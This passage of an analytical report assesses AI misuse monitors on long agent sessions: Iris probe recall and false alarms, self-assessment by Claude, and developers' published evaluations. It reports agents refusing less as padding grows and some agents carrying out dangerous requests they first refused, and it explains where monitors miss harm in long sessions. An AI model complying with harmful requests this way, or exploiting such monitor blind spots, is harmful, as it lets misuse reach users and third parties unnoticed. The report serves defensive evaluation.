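| Kimi K3 as a monitor | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |

The Iris probe's 93.1% recall is measured per chunk, but its 5.4% false-positive rate is measured per session. All four classifiers perform about equally well when judged only by session, and the Iris probe's advantage is in finding the individual harmful chunks. Part of its lead over Kimi K3 may come from learning patterns specific to the model that labelled the data, since the same procedure produced the training and test labels.

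In one test session, a user asked an agent to destroy a company's billing records, presenting the task as routine offboarding. The Iris probe flagged both the request and the agent's command. Kimi K3 scored them 55 and 50 out of 100, below its thresholds of 63 and 73, so it flagged neither.

Most of the probe's false alarms on chunks occurred in sessions that also contained real harm. It flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in those sessions but only 0.8% of the chunks in entirely harmless ones. When the team read some of the flagged chunks from harmful sessions, many appeared to be harmful, so their "harmless" labels were probably wrong. The state carried over from a suspicious chunk may also make the probe more likely to flag the next one. In entirely harmless sessions, the false alarms clustered, with roughly two flagged chunks per flagged session.

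A flag can also come too late. The probe eventually flagged 94% of the 2,828 harmful sessions, but only 66% by the end of the first harmful chunk. Its first flag came before that chunk in 279 sessions, within it in 1,586 and after it in 795. It never flagged the other 168. The delay hardly matters for an offline review, but a live guard may have let the agent run the first harmful command by then.

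At the stricter setting, meant to flag at most 1% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 65% of harmful chunks and 80% of harmful sessions.

### Sessions of up to a million tokens

To see whether false alarms accumulate in long sessions, Alfano and colleagues ran the probe on 3,217 harmless coding sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real users' work with coding agents. The longest session had 1.02 million tokens. With its thresholds unchanged, the probe flagged 18 of the sessions (0.56%). The attention probe flagged 1.62%.

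The rate is about a tenth of that on harmless test sessions, even though some of the coding sessions are far longer. The kind of work explains this better than length does. The test sessions include difficult cases such as legitimate security work, and the probe flagged 19% of one outside supplier's harmless sessions. An operator whose users mostly write ordinary code could lower the threshold to catch more harm, but the probe would then wrongly flag more users who do security work.

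Kimi K3 flagged only one of the coding sessions. But it scored whole sessions after they ended, with a separate threshold, while the probes could raise a false alarm at any token. The longest of the six length groups contains 339 sessions, so even a classifier that flagged none of them could have an actual false-positive rate of up to about 0.9% at that length.

None of the SWE-chat sessions is harmful, so they can't be used to measure recall at a million tokens. The longest session in the main test set has 221,000 tokens. Within that range, the team grouped chunks by how much text came before them and measured partial AUROC in each group. It fell for both the probes and the language models as the preceding text grew, although the Iris probe had the highest estimate in every group. Because partial AUROC depends only on ranking within each group, setting a new threshold for each length would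 not recover the loss.

The decline may not be due to length alone. The groups differ in content, and only 29 sessions have chunks with more than 128,000 tokens before them, so the last estimate is very uncertain. All these sessions came from automated attacks, most of them in environments where a language model simulated the tools' outputs. The team says these outputs can contradict earlier events in long sessions, which could make the late chunks harder to judge.

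Harm also tends to come early in this data. Only 91 of the harmful sessions from the automated attacks and outside suppliers had more than 8,000 tokens before the first harmful chunk. The test therefore contains few sessions like those of Martin and Roger, in which a dangerous command follows hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary work.

### Self-assessment

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking Claude to assess the conversation. The assessment uses the agent's own KV cache, since Claude has just processed the conversation and its keys and values are already in memory. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it is, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and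 adds a one-sentence explanation.

Anthropic tried the basic idea in 2025 by adding a classification prompt to the watched model, as a baseline for other classifiers. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic trained Claude for the new version on example assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for correct formatting, classifying the harm correctly and giving priorities close to the stronger model's. The assessment takes about ten tokens of structured output and adds less than 2% to the computation, while a separate classifier can use nearly a quarter of a system's computing power.

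Zhang and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5's assessments with those of a stronger model prompted as a classifier. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude caught 78% of the conversations that the stronger model labeled potentially harmful and 94% of those it labeled high priority. 凤凰网 reports that in a test of four model sizes, recall at the same false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest.

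A single recall figure for all conversations doesn't measure how well the method works late in a long session. It should do fairly well there, because Claude assesses the conversation after every response, so new harm is always near the end of the text it reads. Martin and Roger's monitors could often identify obvious malicious actions in that position. Harm that depends on something much earlier would still be subject to dilution.

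The reference classifier could also hide a weakness in self-assessment, because recall here means agreement with that classifier, which is itself a language model. If it misses harm in long conversations, self-assessment isn't penalized for missing the same harm, and measured recall could stay high while both models get worse. Testing for this would require harmful content that is known in advance, such as an attack that the testers inserted.

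If the 1% applied to each assessment rather than each conversation, and errors were independent, 87% of harmless 200-turn sessions would get at least one false flag.

Anthropic uses the assessments offline. Every night, according to 凤凰网, the system groups flags by organisation and passes accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to the safety team. A single false flag therefore does little damage, but accounts with more conversations collect more false flags, just as longer sessions do. At a 1% rate, a harmless customer with 1,000 conversations a day would collect about ten ordinary flags, so the limit for review has to account for the number of conversations. Zhang and colleagues report that the system revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

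Self-assessment performed much worse as a live block, lowering attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Attackers who see a block can reword the request and try again. The Iris probe appears far stronger, cutting the estimated success rate of recorded attacks on Beam from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the program that generated those attacks had never been run against the probe and so couldn't adapt to it. Even without that adaptation, the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour tested.

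### What developers publish about long sessions

Developers have published quite different amounts about how their classifiers perform on long inputs.

| System | Longest harmful inputs tested | Longest harmless inputs tested | Results by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini probes (Google DeepMind) | About 900,000 tokens | About 900,000 tokens | Short and very long prompts separately |
| Iris Cyber Probe (Reflection AI) | 221,000 tokens | 1.02 million tokens | Separation by preceding text, false alarms by session length |
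| AprielGuard (ServiceNow) | 32,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | One figure for 8,000 to 32,000 tokens |
| Claude probes (Anthropic) | 20,000 tokens | Production traffic | None |

Of these developers, only Google DeepMind has published recall near a million tokens, and its long attacks were single requests, not agent sessions.

Companies also monitor the agents that their own staff use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) devotes an appendix to this, covering automated offline monitoring and its evaluations separately from sandboxes and blocking classifiers. The report's safety argument includes the claim that catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment in internal use is likely to be mitigated. If such a claim relies on monitoring, the evidence has to include recall on sessions as long as those the agents run, not just an average dominated by short sessions.

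For a blocking classifier, the developer should also report how often the flag comes before the harmful command runs.

### When the agent's refusals change too

A classifier is usually a second line of defence, because the agent itself should refuse harmful requests. If long inputs also make the agent less likely to refuse, more harmful work reaches the classifier when the classifier is most likely to miss it.

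Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Refusals Fail* using AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents simulated tools and both harmful tasks and harmless counterparts. They used the easiest version of each of its 44 tasks, which includes detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to use first. In the main experiment they added up to 200,000 random tokens after the task description.

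| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grew | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly, then jumped near its context limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | Not tested beyond 10,000 tokens |

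The paper's abstract reports that Grok 4 Fast's refusals fall to about 10%, but its results section reports that they fall by half, to about 40%. Both figures show a decline, but the difference is large enough to matter to anyone relying on those refusals.

A fall in refusals doesn't necessarily mean that the agent does more harm. With 200,000 tokens of padding, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks. The range between 5,000 and 50,000 tokens is probably more worrying, because its refusals had begun to fall but its performance had not yet collapsed. GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals don't prove greater caution either, since Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them. With 800,000 tokens of padding, its refusals fell again while its performance kept getting worse.

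Random tokens don't resemble a normal session. GPT-4.1-nano performed better on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction or encyclopedia text, and worst when it consisted of other tasks it had to ignore. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast also performed better when the padding came before the task, as it would if a user made a harmful request late in a session. The team reached three of the four models through an intermediary service, whose own filters may have caused some refusals. The models are also from 2025, so the figures are better evidence of how unpredictable the effect can be than of how current agents behave.

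Some agents refused only after calling a tool. These delayed refusals were a small share of the total but became relatively more common with long padding, especially for Grok 4 Fast. A classifier that checks only the request and the final answer would miss whatever the agent did before it refused.

Under pressure, an agent may also carry out a request it first refused, whatever the length of the session. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools over many turns, measures how often this happens with dangerous requests within a single session. The rate was 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and at most 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. An early refusal is therefore weak evidence that the rest of a session is safe, and a classifier has to keep monitoring the session after a refusal.

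The combined effect can be much larger than either change alone. Suppose an agent carries out 20% of harmful requests in short sessions and the classifier misses 10% of the harmful work. If the two failures are independent, 2% of harmful requests succeed unnoticed. Now suppose the agent carries out 60% in long sessions and the classifier misses 50%. The share that succeeds unnoticed rises to 30%, fifteen times as high, although the agent's failure rate rose only threefold and the classifier's fivefold.

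If the agent and the classifier fail in the same sessions, up to half of all harmful requests could succeed unnoticed. Some overlap is likely, because the same padding affects both. It could be greatest with self-assessment, where one model both decides whether to refuse and judges the result. To measure the overlap, a developer has to run the agent and the classifier on the same long sessions and count how often they fail together, because separate tests can't show this.
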